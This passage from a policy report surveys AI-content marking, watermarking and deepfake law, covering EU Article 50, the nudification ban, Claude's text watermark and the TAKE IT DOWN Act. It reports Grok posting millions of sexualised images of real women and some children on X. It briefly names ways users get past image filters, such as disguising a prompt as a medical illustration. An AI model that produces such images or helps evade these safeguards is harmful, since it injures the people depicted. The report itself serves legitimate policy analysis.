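The 38% figure overstates how many services mark their images reliably, because five of the 19 services marked only some of their images and six relied entirely on metadata, which social networks often strip from uploaded files. But the researchers may have missed marks that companies never disclosed, so the true share could be somewhat higher.

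The 92% and 38% figures differ mostly because they measure different things, rather than because of hypocrisy. The first is an average score for sixteen large companies that had signed a promise, half of which did not make images. The second is a share of the services that an ordinary person finds when looking for an image generator, and most of their owners had made no promise.

Companies' observed practice could also differ from their published statements, which Wang and colleagues relied on. The two agree fairly well on machine-readable marks. Five signatories (OpenAI, Google, Adobe, Microsoft and Stability AI) had their own service among the 50, and all five services marked their images. Only Adobe's also labelled the deepfake visibly, which the White House commitments had not clearly required.

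Companies seem to mark AI-generated images when it suits them. Rijsbosch and colleagues suggest that large companies want to keep such images out of their training data and off their own platforms. A hidden mark helps with both and, unlike a visible label, doesn't spoil the picture for the customer. Five of the nine services that offered a visible mark let users remove it, in some cases by paying for a subscription.

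Both studies describe the market before the AI Act's marking duties began to apply in August 2026, so they show what companies did voluntarily, but not how many comply today. There is less evidence about platforms. Barrington (2025) wrote in *Generative AI is Neither Too Unprecedented Nor Too New to Regulate* that investigations had found major platforms still failing to tell users whether content was synthetic, but she gave no figures.

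### Grok

Around the start of 2026, xAI chose not to use the control it had over its chatbot Grok, a large hosted service. Elon Musk controls both xAI and the social network X. Users of X could reply to a photograph of a real person and ask Grok to show the person in a bikini or a sexual pose, and Grok posted the result publicly.

The New York Times (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok in nine days and conservatively estimated that at least 41% of them, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, classified 12,995 images in a sample of 20,000 as sexualised and extrapolated to about 3 million of the 4.6 million that Grok had made in eleven days. This higher estimate includes images of men and children as well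 as women.

The group also estimated that about 23,000 of the images showed children. This estimate is uncertain because it implies only about a hundred such pictures in the sample, though even a hundred would be appalling. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* adds that the group used an AI tool to sort the images and did not look at the prompts. Its total therefore includes both altered photographs of real people and pictures of invented ones.

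X first blamed its users. In an early January statement quoted in Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), it warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. On 9 January xAI limited the editing of existing images to paying users, in effect selling access to the feature that had caused the outcry. Five days later, X restricted Grok's ability to undress real people.

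Technical difficulty does not explain much of this. xAI ran the model on its own servers and could see every request, and an affiliated network published the results. Its image generator had passed Rijsbosch and colleagues' test for machine-readable marks, but the marks did not protect the women in the pictures. Once the company decided to act, it introduced restrictions within days, although they did not stop all such images. *UK regulator reviews X’s compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026) notes that Reuters found Grok still making sexualised images of people even after users said the subjects did not consent.

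The January restrictions came after governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had begun to investigate, so it is hard to separate the effect of public pressure from that of the fear of penalties. The British regulator Ofcom, for instance, can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue.

The formal proceedings have moved slowly. In October 2026 Ofcom announced that it had gathered its evidence and would decide whether X had met its duties to protect people in Britain from illegal content. If it suspects a breach, it must still issue a provisional view and let X respond. Vergnolle (2026) reports in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that the European Commission had not decided its case under the Act at the start of December. The Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services create, and she found that none of X's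 three annual reports had assessed Grok. The EU has meanwhile banned tools that make such images.

### GPT-2 and the next supplier

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. It had trained four sizes of the model but published only the smallest, with 124 million parameters, because it feared that people would misuse the larger ones. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November, about nine months after the announcement.

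OpenAI used the time to learn about the risks. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, barely more than the next-largest version, which scored 6.72, and the small difference made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. A group at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though it acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. It is therefore unclear whether the delay prevented any harm, as with the pause before Asilomar.

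The episode is the best evidence that caution can spread. Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington adopted staged releases of their own, and the start-up AI21 Labs published only a small version of its text generator. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, an independent researcher named Connor Leahy announced that he had replicated GPT-2 and would publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI, but later changed his mind.

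But the gap soon closed. By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and students were among those who had done so, according to its report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). By November, other organisations had published larger models. OpenAI concluded that determined people could build such a model whether or not it released its own.

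Delaying GPT-2 in 2019 also cost OpenAI little, because it did not yet sell access to its language models. A company that delays a model by nine months today gives up revenue and may lose customers permanently. The largest current models are far more expensive to copy than GPT-2 was, so restraint by frontier developers could stay effective for longer. Restraint helps less with AI-generated images, because people can already download capable image generators and run them at home.

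### Where restraint is enough

Restraint works best at large hosted services with reputations to protect, where the company controls the model unless someone steals the weights. These companies mostly mark their AI-generated images voluntarily, and their filters probably stop many casual users. They are less dependable about safeguards that annoy customers, such as visible labels and text watermarks.

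A developer's caution mostly affects whether and when it releases an open-weight model, and another supplier may release a similar one a few months later. Rijsbosch and colleagues found the fewest marks on AI-generated content in apps built on such models.

A firm that profits from harmful content may have complete control over its system and good filters, yet leave the filters off. Appeals to professional caution will have little effect on managers who neither share that caution nor expect consequences for ignoring it. Competitors' restraint may even help the firm's business, since the customers they refuse can turn to it instead.

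## Laws that require AI-generated content to be marked and labelled

The European Union, China and California now require some of the marks and labels that developers were reluctant to add voluntarily. Between them, their laws impose three duties. A developer must put a machine-readable mark in what its system produces, so that software can recognise it. A deployer must put a visible label on some of what it publishes, so that people can recognise it without software. A company that offers a chatbot must tell people that they are talking to a machine.

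Suppose a local newspaper uses an image generator to make a realistic picture of a flooded town square and prints it beside an article that a chatbot drafted. Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, the developers of the two systems must mark the picture and the text. The newspaper must label the picture, but it can leave the article unlabelled if an editor has properly checked it. If the newspaper's website has an automated helpdesk, readers must be told that it is automated.

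### Article 50 and its exceptions

These duties took effect on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain them with dozens of examples. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The provider of a chatbot must build the notice into the system. No notice is needed if the system is obviously an AI, but the Commission wants almost no doubt to remain. A coding assistant sold only to professional programmers qualifies for this exemption, while a robotic pet that closely resembles a real animal does not. Police may use an undercover AI agent if a law authorises it, but a chatbot through which the public reports crimes must identify itself as an AI.

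The marking duty also falls on the provider and covers images, audio, video and text. The provider must also make sure that people who come across the content have a way to detect the mark. Standard editing is exempt, and the Commission's examples include correcting grammar, removing red-eye from a photograph and translating a text. Summarising a text is not exempt, and neither is removing a person from a photograph if that changes the photograph's meaning. Source code, very short outputs such as image captions, and messages that only machines read fall outside the duty.

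Deployers have to label deepfakes, a term the Commission reads broadly. The Act refers to content that resembles "existing" people, places or events, but the Commission considers it enough that they could plausibly exist. A realistic video of an invented person can therefore be a deepfake, while a picture of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower is not. The duty applies even if the deployer does not intend to deceive anyone. For example, a company that shows its staff a lifelike synthetic version of the chief executive congratulating them has to label the video. People must be able to notice the label without a tool, so the developer's hidden mark does not satisfy this duty. A lighter rule applies to works that are evidently artistic, satirical or fictional, under which the disclosure must not spoil the work.

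The duty to label text is much narrower. It covers only text published to inform the public on a matter of public interest, so it applies to a storm warning on social media but not to a fantasy novel. Such text needs no label if a person has reviewed it and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it. The Commission expects the reviewer to know the subject and at least check the facts. The exemption lapses if an AI system rewrites the text after the editor has approved it. Deepfakes have no such exemption, so a newspaper must label a deepfake of a flooded square even if its editor has approved it.

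Under this exception, careful publishers don't have to add a label that might mislead readers about how much work people put into an article. But the duty then falls mostly on publishers who check nothing, and they are probably the least likely to comply.

The grace period for older systems, which ended on 2 December 2026, covered only the marking duty, so deployers had to use visible labels from August. However, according to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content*, nobody has to mark or label material that was available before August.

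Article 50 places few obligations on platforms, although that is where most people see AI-generated content. A platform that only hosts other people's posts is not a deployer, and the Commission encourages but does not require it to preserve the marks on content it receives. The Digital Services Act lists prominent labels on deceptively realistic material as one way for the largest platforms to reduce the risks their services create.

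### The Code of Practice

The AI Act requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, but it does not specify how to build them. The Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content provides that detail in one section for providers and another for deployers.

Providers who sign the code promise to combine several marking techniques, because each fails in different circumstances. Digitally signed metadata can record where a file came from but is easy to lose, while a watermark is harder to remove but carries less information. *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Munch, 2026) lists the providers' other main commitments: to offer a detection tool whose results an ordinary person can understand, test their marks before putting a system on the market, train the relevant staff and keep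 a record of how they comply. Deployers promise to place labels where people will notice them. Agence Europe describes three free icons they may use: one for deepfakes, one for content made entirely by AI and one for content that AI has partly altered.

About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July 2026, roughly half of them small, new companies. The European Commission counted 266 signatories on 18 November. Of these, 103 had signed the providers' section and 219 the deployers' section. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Black Forest Labs have signed as providers. The Commission's list includes neither xAI nor Stability AI.

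A company that signs the Code of Practice must accept a whole section rather than choose individual commitments, though it may withdraw later. In *How to sign the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026), the European Commission promises that enforcement against signatories will focus on whether they follow the Code. A company that does not sign may have to compare its own methods with the Code's, point by point.

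### Provenance metadata

The most widely used standard for signed metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that had more than 6,000 members and affiliates by early 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide*.

When an image generator creates a picture, it writes a short record of which tool made it. It then calculates a hash, a short string of characters that would change if anyone altered the picture, and signs the record and the hash with a private cryptographic key. A viewer's software checks the signature with the matching public key and recalculates the hash. If both checks succeed, the viewer knows who signed the record and that nobody has changed the file since. A photo editor that supports the standard can add its own signed record, so the file builds up a history.

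A record with a valid signature can still be false, and a file without a signature may have lost it. Screenshots do not carry over the metadata, and neither does text copied from a document into an email. The Commission's guidelines accept metadata alone only in narrow cases, such as a car's navigation system whose output cannot leave the car. Developers need a mark in the words themselves for text that people often copy and paste.

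### How to hide a mark in word choices

A language model writes one token at a time, giving every possible next token a probability and then drawing one at random. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) uses the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". The next word could well be "grey" or "overcast", and most readers would not mind which.

A text watermark works by biasing the model's choice of words. In a simple version, software combines a secret key with the last few words and uses the result to split the vocabulary into two halves, one of them favoured. The split looks random and changes with every word. The software slightly raises the model's scores for the favoured words before the model draws its next word. Across a long passage, the model picks favoured words more often than it would by chance. A detector with the same key repeats the split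 at each word and counts the favoured words. It doesn't need access to the model or the prompt, and the text looks ordinary to a reader without the key.

In a 200-word passage written without the key, about 100 words will be favoured by chance, with a standard deviation of 7.1 (the square root of 200 × 0.5 × 0.5). If the detector finds 130 favoured words, or 65%, the count is 30 above the expected number. That is 4.2 standard deviations (30 ÷ 7.1), or a z-score of 4.2. Fewer than one in 50,000 unwatermarked texts would score that high by chance.

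Longer passages give much stronger evidence. At the same 65% rate, a 50-word passage has a z-score of only about 2.1, which is weak evidence, while an 800-word passage has a z-score of 8.5.

The model must also have a real choice of words. Suppose it could choose only 20 of the 200 words freely. The watermark would then yield 13 favoured words among those 20, and chance would yield about 90 among the other 180, for a total of 103 and a z-score of 0.4. More than a third of unwatermarked texts would score at least that high. Short factual answers and computer code are hard to mark for this reason, since a program often stops working if one term changes.

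The detector's operator decides how high a text must score to be flagged. With a strict threshold, the detector might wrongly flag one unwatermarked text in 100,000. If schools, employers and publishers checked 100 million texts that people wrote themselves, it would still wrongly flag about 1,000 of them. If they also checked 10 million watermarked texts and the detector found half, it would correctly flag 5 million. Because nearly every flag would be correct, the 1,000 innocent authors would find it harder to be believed. A stricter threshold would protect more of them but miss more watermarked texts.

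### SynthID-Text's tournament

Raising the scores of favoured words changes how often the model uses them, which can slightly reduce quality. Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text can avoid this by changing only how the random draw works. Google uses it in its Gemini chatbot, and Anthropic has adapted it for Claude.

At each step, the system draws several candidate words from the model's own probabilities. Suppose it draws "grey", "overcast", "grey" again and "damp". The key and the preceding words determine a pseudorandom value for each different word, here 0 for "grey" and 1 for "overcast" and "damp". The system then runs a tournament, comparing the candidates in pairs and keeping the one with the higher value, or choosing at random if they tie. "Overcast" beats the first "grey", and "damp" beats the second. The two winners get new values for the final, 1 for "overcast" and 0 for "damp", so the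 model writes "overcast". More rounds produce a stronger mark. The detector recalculates the values of the words in the text and averages them, and a high average suggests that a tournament chose the words.

Words to which the model assigns a low probability seldom enter the tournament. If only one word is right, all four candidates are the same and the key has no effect. In the setting Google calls non-distortionary, each word wins, on average across all possible keys, as often as the model would have chosen it without the tournament. This guarantee covers single answers. With a fixed key, several answers to the same prompt can become more alike than they would otherwise be, although developers can reduce this effect.

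### The dispute over Claude

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that it would watermark the text of every new Claude model and that users could not turn the watermark off. The watermark applies worldwide because Anthropic had no lasting way to limit it to Europe. By December, Anthropic's help page *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with text watermarks, including older ones. Text from six of the older models may not carry the watermark if a user changes the settings that control how the model chooses words.

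Nemecek and colleagues sorted users' fierce objections into four claims: that the watermark makes Claude's output worse, especially code; that it secretly identifies the user; that anyone can easily remove it, which makes it useless; and that nobody can remove it. The third and fourth claims contradict each other. A tool that claimed to remove the watermark collected more than ten thousand stars (a kind of bookmark) on the code-sharing site GitHub within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked.

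Edwards (2026), in *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think*, reports that fiction writers also feared for their reputations, worrying that a detected mark would brand their work as machine-made when Claude had only helped with it. Anthropic says that if Claude corrects only the grammar, nearly all the words remain the author's and the mark may be too faint to detect. However, a translation carries the full watermark because Claude chooses every word, and the detector cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that it heavily edited.

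The Commission counts translation as standard editing, so Anthropic is marking more than the law requires. Edwards, a law professor, argues that this is lawful because the Act exempts some content from marking but never forbids marking it. She blames any harm to reputations on what people wrongly infer from a watermark. That may be fair to Anthropic, but it doesn't help a novelist whose publisher draws the wrong inference.

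Edwards also thinks a company can use a removable watermark without breaking the law, because the Act requires watermarks to be robust only as far as is technically feasible, and no text watermark survives thorough rewriting or translation.

### Tests on prose and code

Nobody outside Anthropic can compare Claude's output with and without its watermark. Nemecek and colleagues therefore tested the public version of SynthID-Text, in its non-distortionary setting, on two smaller open-weight models, Google's Gemma-2-9B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

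Each model answered 500 open-ended questions three times. Two answers used the same random seed, one with the watermark and one without. The third used a different seed and no watermark, to show how much two ordinary answers differ. On prose, the watermark made no more difference than changing the seed. Another AI model compared the answers without being told which were watermarked and rated most pairs as ties. Overall, it preferred the watermarked answer 50.1% of the time for Gemma and 51.5% for Llama.

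The researchers then gave the models 364 programming problems, with ten attempts at each. They also measured how well a detector could find the watermark when its threshold was set to flag 1% of unwatermarked texts.

| Result | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that worked, with watermark | 61.8% | 60.7% |
| Programs that worked, without watermark | 61.4% | 63.8% |
| Watermarked prose detected at 200 tokens | 39% | 39% |
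| Watermarked prose detected at 400 tokens | 59% | 56% |
| Separation of marked from unmarked prose (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Separation of marked from unmarked code | 0.55 | 0.57 |

The watermark lowered Llama's share of correct programs by about three percentage points and had no measurable effect on Gemma's. Users who said that watermarking must ruin code were therefore mostly wrong about this method. But the detector could hardly recognise watermarked code. More than a quarter of the programs were identical, character for character, with and without the watermark, and most were short.

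Even on prose, the detector missed 61% of the watermarked passages of 200 tokens, and it would miss more at a threshold strict enough for accusing people. The mark in the worked example above was much stronger than the mark in these passages. The researchers used a simple average to detect the watermark, and the trained detector that Google also provides might miss fewer passages. They tested only English prompts and used an AI model rather than people to judge the quality of the prose.

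Nemecek and colleagues treat the failure of watermarks on code as a legal problem because they assume Article 50 covers code like any other text. The Commission's guidelines exclude source code, and if the courts agree, a provider faces no legal consequences for this failure.

### What outsiders cannot check

The paper mainly argues that outsiders cannot verify the users' objections or most of Anthropic's assurances. Tests on Gemma and Llama provide evidence about the watermarking method, but Claude uses that method with settings that Anthropic has not published. Anthropic may apply the watermark strongly or weakly, and may switch it off when Claude's freedom to choose between words falls below some threshold.

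Anthropic promises that its watermark contains nothing about the user, and the published method carries no message. But a company could still use the watermark for surveillance by giving each customer a different key and later checking whose key matches a text. This would add nothing to the text, and from outside the system would look the same as one with a single key. There is no evidence that Anthropic does this, but only an auditor with access to its keys could rule it out.

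Outsiders can check one of the assurances, Anthropic's denial that it inserts hidden characters or uses extra tokens, and people who examined Claude's output found that it was true. Google compared nearly twenty million live Gemini responses and found no difference in users' ratings, but it ran the test itself and published only the totals.

Nemecek and colleagues want companies to release matched outputs with and without the watermark, provide detectors that give a score instead of a yes-or-no answer, and disclose their settings. A company could do this alone. The paper's other three proposals need accredited auditors, an agreed testing method, and a common interface for checking a text against every provider's detector, none of which exist yet.

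The gap has since narrowed a little, though not on the question about keys. Anthropic now lets regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, independent researchers and some other organisations apply to use its detector, so researchers could start measuring how well the mark survives editing. Anyone who saved answers from an older Claude model before Anthropic watermarked it could also roughly compare their quality with that of its watermarked answers, though the company may have changed other things in the meantime.

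Ordinary readers still cannot check whether Claude wrote a suspicious letter. Under the Commission's guidelines, detection must be available to anyone who may be exposed to the content. Anthropic limits it to a list of eligible organisations, which seems to fall short of that requirement, although Anthropic describes its arrangement as consistent with the Code. Google had no public tool for text from its hosted Gemini models either, according to a reply on its developer forum. The guidelines allow companies to use their own detection systems until common standards emerge.

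### China, California and Congress

The Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies issued labelling rules in March 2025. The rules took effect on 1 September 2025, earlier than the EU's. Providers must put a hidden label in a file's metadata that identifies the content as AI-generated and names the provider. They must also add a visible or audible label where the content could mislead the public, a task that the EU leaves to deployers.

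Chinese platforms must look for the hidden label and tell users what they find. If the metadata identifies a video as AI-generated, the platform labels it as AI-generated. If the metadata is missing but the uploader declares that AI made the video, the platform labels it as possibly AI-generated. If the platform finds only other traces of AI, it labels the video as suspected AI-generated content. People who post AI-generated content must declare it, and nobody may maliciously remove a label or supply tools for doing so. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has no equivalent ban, and Edwards concludes that the developer of the Claude watermark remover did not breach the Act.

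These rules close some of the gaps in the European system, but they also give the state more control over speech. A hidden label that names the provider can help investigators trace fraud, but also help censors trace jokes about officials. Marks can limit speech in democracies too, if platforms begin to treat marked or unmarked content as suspect. Edwards cites a 2026 British parliamentary briefing that found no major platform yet filtered posts by watermark.

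California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942) took effect in August 2026 after a delay, in the same week as the European rules, as the law firm Barnes & Thornburg noted. It covers providers whose generative systems have more than a million monthly users. They must put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, offer users the option of a visible one, and provide a free detection tool. Edwards describes the tool as covering text as well, but the statute's duties refer only to images, video and audio, so a company could comply without watermarking any text. From 2027, large platforms will also have to avoid stripping provenance data from content they host, as far as is technically feasible. The EU's Article 50 only encourages this step.

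Congress has discussed a national labelling rule for several years. In 2023, Senators Brian Schatz and John Kennedy introduced an AI Labeling Act that would have required a clear and conspicuous notice on AI-generated content, but it lapsed when that Congress ended. The AI Labeling Act of 2026 is a newer bill. The wider dispute about preemption includes whether a federal law should displace state rules such as California's.

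### What a label does to readers

Legislators usually justify labels by saying that people will make better judgements if they know where content came from. Experiments only modestly support this claim.

In 2024 Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi published two experiments in which 4,976 people in the United States and Britain read news headlines with or without a label saying that AI had generated them. The label made people rate both true and false headlines as less accurate and less worth sharing, so it did not help them tell the two apart. It lowered ratings whether a person or an AI system had written the headline, and the effect was about a third as large as that of a label calling the headline false. Participants seemed to assume that "AI-generated" meant no person had been involved.

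These results support Europe's exception for text that an editor has checked, since a label would reduce readers' trust in an accurate article. They also suggest that the Code's separate icons for fully and partly AI-made content could be useful if readers learn the difference.

Labels seem to do even less to reduce persuasion. In a study released in 2025, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies. They told some participants that an AI system had written the argument, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing about the author. The arguments moved people's views by almost ten percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference, although nearly everyone who saw a label believed it. People may reasonably find a good argument convincing even when they know a machine wrote it, since its origin doesn't make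 it worse.

Neither experiment involved deepfakes, for which labels have a clearer purpose. Viewers who learn that a video of a minister taking a bribe is artificial know that it isn't evidence of a bribe, which is much more useful than knowing that software drafted a headline. But people who want to deceive leave labels off, and viewers who are used to seeing labels on artificial videos may even find an unlabelled one more convincing.

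## Laws that forbid harmful content and test the maker's safeguards

A label on a fake nude picture of a schoolgirl hardly helps her, because classmates who know that an app made it may still share it. Seck and Maier point out in *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* (2026) that labelling neither prevents people from making these pictures nor gives victims redress. People had downloaded "nudification" apps, which undress people in photographs, 483 million times by April 2026, according to Legal 500's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026), a guide by a law firm that represents victims.

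European law already dealt with some of this abuse. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to remove illegal material once they know of it, and from 2027 a directive will make it a crime throughout the EU to produce and publish intimate deepfakes. But the Digital Services Act covers only online services such as platforms and search engines, so it may not apply to the maker of a standalone app.

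While the EU's institutions were debating a ban, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, argued that existing laws were enough to secure a degree of compliance, according to Agence Europe's *Explicit ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes*. On the day the ban took effect, she said removing content afterwards or being transparent about it was "not nearly enough", as quoted in Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect*. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, complains in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that legislators rushed the ban and bypassed the AI Act's own procedure for reviewing its prohibitions.

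### What the EU now forbids

Two prohibitions were added to Article 5 of the AI Act on 2 December 2026. One covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio to show an identifiable person's intimate parts or to show that person in sexually explicit activity. Such material is lawful only if the person has freely and explicitly consented to it. Posing nude for a photographer, for example, does not count as consent to a generated picture.

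The other prohibition covers child sexual abuse material. It applies regardless of consent and extends to wholly synthetic material in which no real child appears. The European Union's amending regulation explains the limits of both prohibitions, mostly in its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before a law's articles.

| What the system produces | Does a prohibition cover it? |
|---|---|
| Realistic nude of an identifiable adult who has not consented | Yes |
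| The same picture with the person's explicit consent | No |
| Realistic nude of an invented adult | No |
| Realistic sexual image of an invented child | Yes |
| Cartoonish or physically impossible nude of a real adult | No |
| Real adult in a bikini | Usually not |
| Existing intimate photograph of an adult with a new background | No |
| Existing photograph altered to expose more of an adult's body without consent | Yes, if it shows intimate parts |

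Many of the pictures that Grok posted on X showed women in bikinis. When Seck and Maier reviewed the drafts, they warned that the ban might not cover such pictures.

### The safeguards test

Almost any capable image generator could produce forbidden material if someone tried hard enough. The ban therefore does not depend on capability alone. It forbids a provider to market a system whose intended purpose is to make such material. It also forbids general-purpose tools that meet both of these conditions:

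- The forbidden output is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result of the system's design, training or features, and users can get it without significantly modifying the system.
- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards that reliably prevent the output and correct any misuse that the provider observes or hears about.

The word "reproducible" excludes flukes, such as when a request for a beach scene returns a nude once and nobody can make it happen again. An output is reproducible if a forum post gives a wording that produces it nine times out of ten.

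According to the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. Examples include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, checking prompts, scanning output, restricting use, detecting abuse, and letting people report it. The provider must also account for foreseeable tricks, such as describing a classmate's photograph as a medical illustration.

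The article requires safeguards to "reliably prevent" the output, while the recital allows measures that "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. Seck and Maier note that no technical safeguard can stop every such image. A court that required perfect prevention would in effect ban most image generators, so courts will probably adopt the less strict reading.

The rule for deployers is simpler, because they break the law only if they use a system for the purpose of making forbidden material. An advertising agency that uses a poorly protected generator for pictures of furniture commits no offence if the generator accidentally produces a nude.

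### Three image tools

A provider cannot lawfully offer an app in the EU that advertises that it can undress anyone in a photograph the user supplies, because the app's purpose is to make forbidden material. Having users tick a box to say they have permission would probably not make the app lawful. Under the recitals, an app may make intimate images of consenting adults, but only if its provider has a reliable way to collect and demonstrate consent. Seck and Maier worry that these consent checks would harm the privacy of the people who undergo them, especially sex workers.

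A general image service, by contrast, might block requests to undress people, scan each finished picture, suspend accounts that keep trying and answer abuse reports within hours. If a user still finds a wording that gets past the filters, the provider has probably not broken the law, provided that its safeguards match those of careful competitors and it can show how rarely they fail. But the provider must also correct misuse, so it would probably be breaking the law if it received ten reports about the same wording and left it working for a month.

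Another general service has an equally capable model, but its only safeguard is a clause in its terms of use that forbids sexual images of real people. Users can still make these images by ignoring the clause, and the provider can easily foresee that some will. William Fry notes that usage restrictions are only one of several measures in the recitals, and concludes that a provider would struggle to show that contract terms alone were adequate.

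The test is harder to apply to open-weight models. If a user can disable a model's filter by deleting one line of code, that is probably not a significant modification, so the developer remains responsible. Retraining the model on sexual images for several days probably is significant. It is less clear how a court would treat a small add-on that anyone can download and install in a minute. *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026), by the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch, supported a ban on systems without adequate safeguards but warned legislators not to endanger open-source development through overregulation.

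### Who decides what is adequate

The law now holds providers of general-purpose tools to the standard of a competent and careful provider. Courts apply much the same standard to surgeons, who may be liable for skipping a precaution that colleagues routinely take, though a patient's death alone does not prove negligence. The habits of cautious AI developers acquire legal force in the same way. If most large services scan their output, a provider that does not will find it hard to argue that its safeguards are state of the art, and it will have to keep up as the others improve.

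If the industry as a whole were careless, it could lower such a standard. The recitals partly guard against this because measures must demonstrably work as well as match the state of the art.

Providers make the first judgement themselves. William Fry advises them to keep a written assessment of whether forbidden output is foreseeable, evidence that they have tested their safeguards, and a process for acting on reports. Testing safeguards against child sexual abuse material is difficult because the tester may create some. The recitals accept such tests where national law provides a defence, so a developer may need different legal advice in different countries.

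The Commission published draft guidelines on 2 December and is taking comments until 8 January 2027. Sky TG24's *Deepfake sessuali e AI* (2026) reports that they supplement the existing guidelines on the Act's other prohibitions, which the European Commission describes as non-binding. Berliner Zeitung's *KI-Nacktbilder sind seit 2. Dezember EU-weit verboten* (2026) notes that providers will not know which safeguards the Commission considers adequate for image generators until the new guidelines are final. Regulators will then judge particular systems, and the Court of Justice will have final authority to interpret the law. Seck and Maier asked legislators to make providers explain their safeguards in enough detail for independent technologists to test the claims.

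### Enforcement since 2 December

A provider that breaks the ban faces the AI Act's highest fines. Authorities can also pull a system from the EU market, according to Euronews (2026). National regulators and the Commission's AI Office share enforcement, and The Brussels Times (2026) reports that individuals and organisations can complain to them or go directly to court. If national authorities ask the AI Office to act against a system under its sole supervision, the Office has four months to say whether it will.

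For chatbots inside very large platforms, such as Grok, the AI Office starts with the risk assessments the platform has made under the Digital Services Act. Such a platform must also assess a new feature before launching it. Seck and Maier infer from the large number of images on X that the company probably made no good-faith assessment of Grok's image editing.

On the first day of the ban, the Commission sent requests for information under the Digital Services Act to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta. It asked whether nudification apps were available through their services, how they had assessed the risk of fuelling gender-based violence, and what they did to stop users, including minors, from downloading illegal apps. Such requests can lead to a formal investigation but do not mean that a company has broken the law.

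The choice of companies makes sense because people often find these apps mainly through app stores, according to StartupCafe's *Intră în aplicare interzicerea aplicațiilor AI de „nudificare” în Uniunea Europeană* (2026). A European regulator may struggle to collect a fine from an anonymous developer on another continent, but Apple or Google can remove the developer's app. Neither fines nor removal does much to stop someone from using a model already installed at home.

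### Removal by platforms

In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law on 19 May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly share, or threaten to share, intimate images without consent, whether real or AI-generated. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request, along with any identical copies they know of. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, enforces the removal requirement and can seek up to $53,088 per violation, according to IBTimes UK (2026). Newsroom America (2026) reported on 20 May that the FTC had sent warning letters to a dozen websites.

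This duty is much easier to apply than the EU's safeguards test, since nobody has to examine how a model works. It also covers real photographs that someone has leaked. But the victim has to find the picture before she can ask for its removal, and many people can save it within the 48 hours allowed for taking it down. A cropped or recoloured version is not an identical copy, so she may have to make a new request for it. The duty also doesn't stop the app that made the picture from making others.

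### Suing the company that built the tool

American victims could instead sue the developer. In *Deepfake Liability*, Gordon-Tapiero, Kaplan and Parchomovsky (2026) argue that AI companies are better defendants than users or platforms. The users who make deepfakes are hard to identify and usually cannot pay damages, and Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The paper argues that AI companies profit from their tools, know about the harm and are best placed to prevent it.

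The proposal relies on the design defect in product liability law. Courts can hold a manufacturer liable if it sold, say, a power saw without a guard that it could reasonably have fitted. On the same principle, an AI company would have to make sure its product does not let people easily, anonymously and untraceably create sexual deepfakes of identifiable individuals. A company that failed might have to compensate the victim or surrender its profits.

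A jury would consider nearly the same question as a European regulator, but only after someone had suffered harm. Any compensation would go to the victim, whereas fines go to public authorities. But the victim would have to pay for a lawsuit and prove which company's tool made the picture, which may be impossible if the picture carries no trace of its origin. That is a good reason to treat untraceable output as a defect. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues also argue that Section 230 does not protect AI developers, which the companies would presumably contest.

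### Free expression, satire and over-blocking

All of these rules restrict expression to some degree. The European Union's amending regulation acknowledges this but defends its ban on intimate material as narrow. The ban covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people who have not consented, and providers of general-purpose AI need only take reasonable measures.

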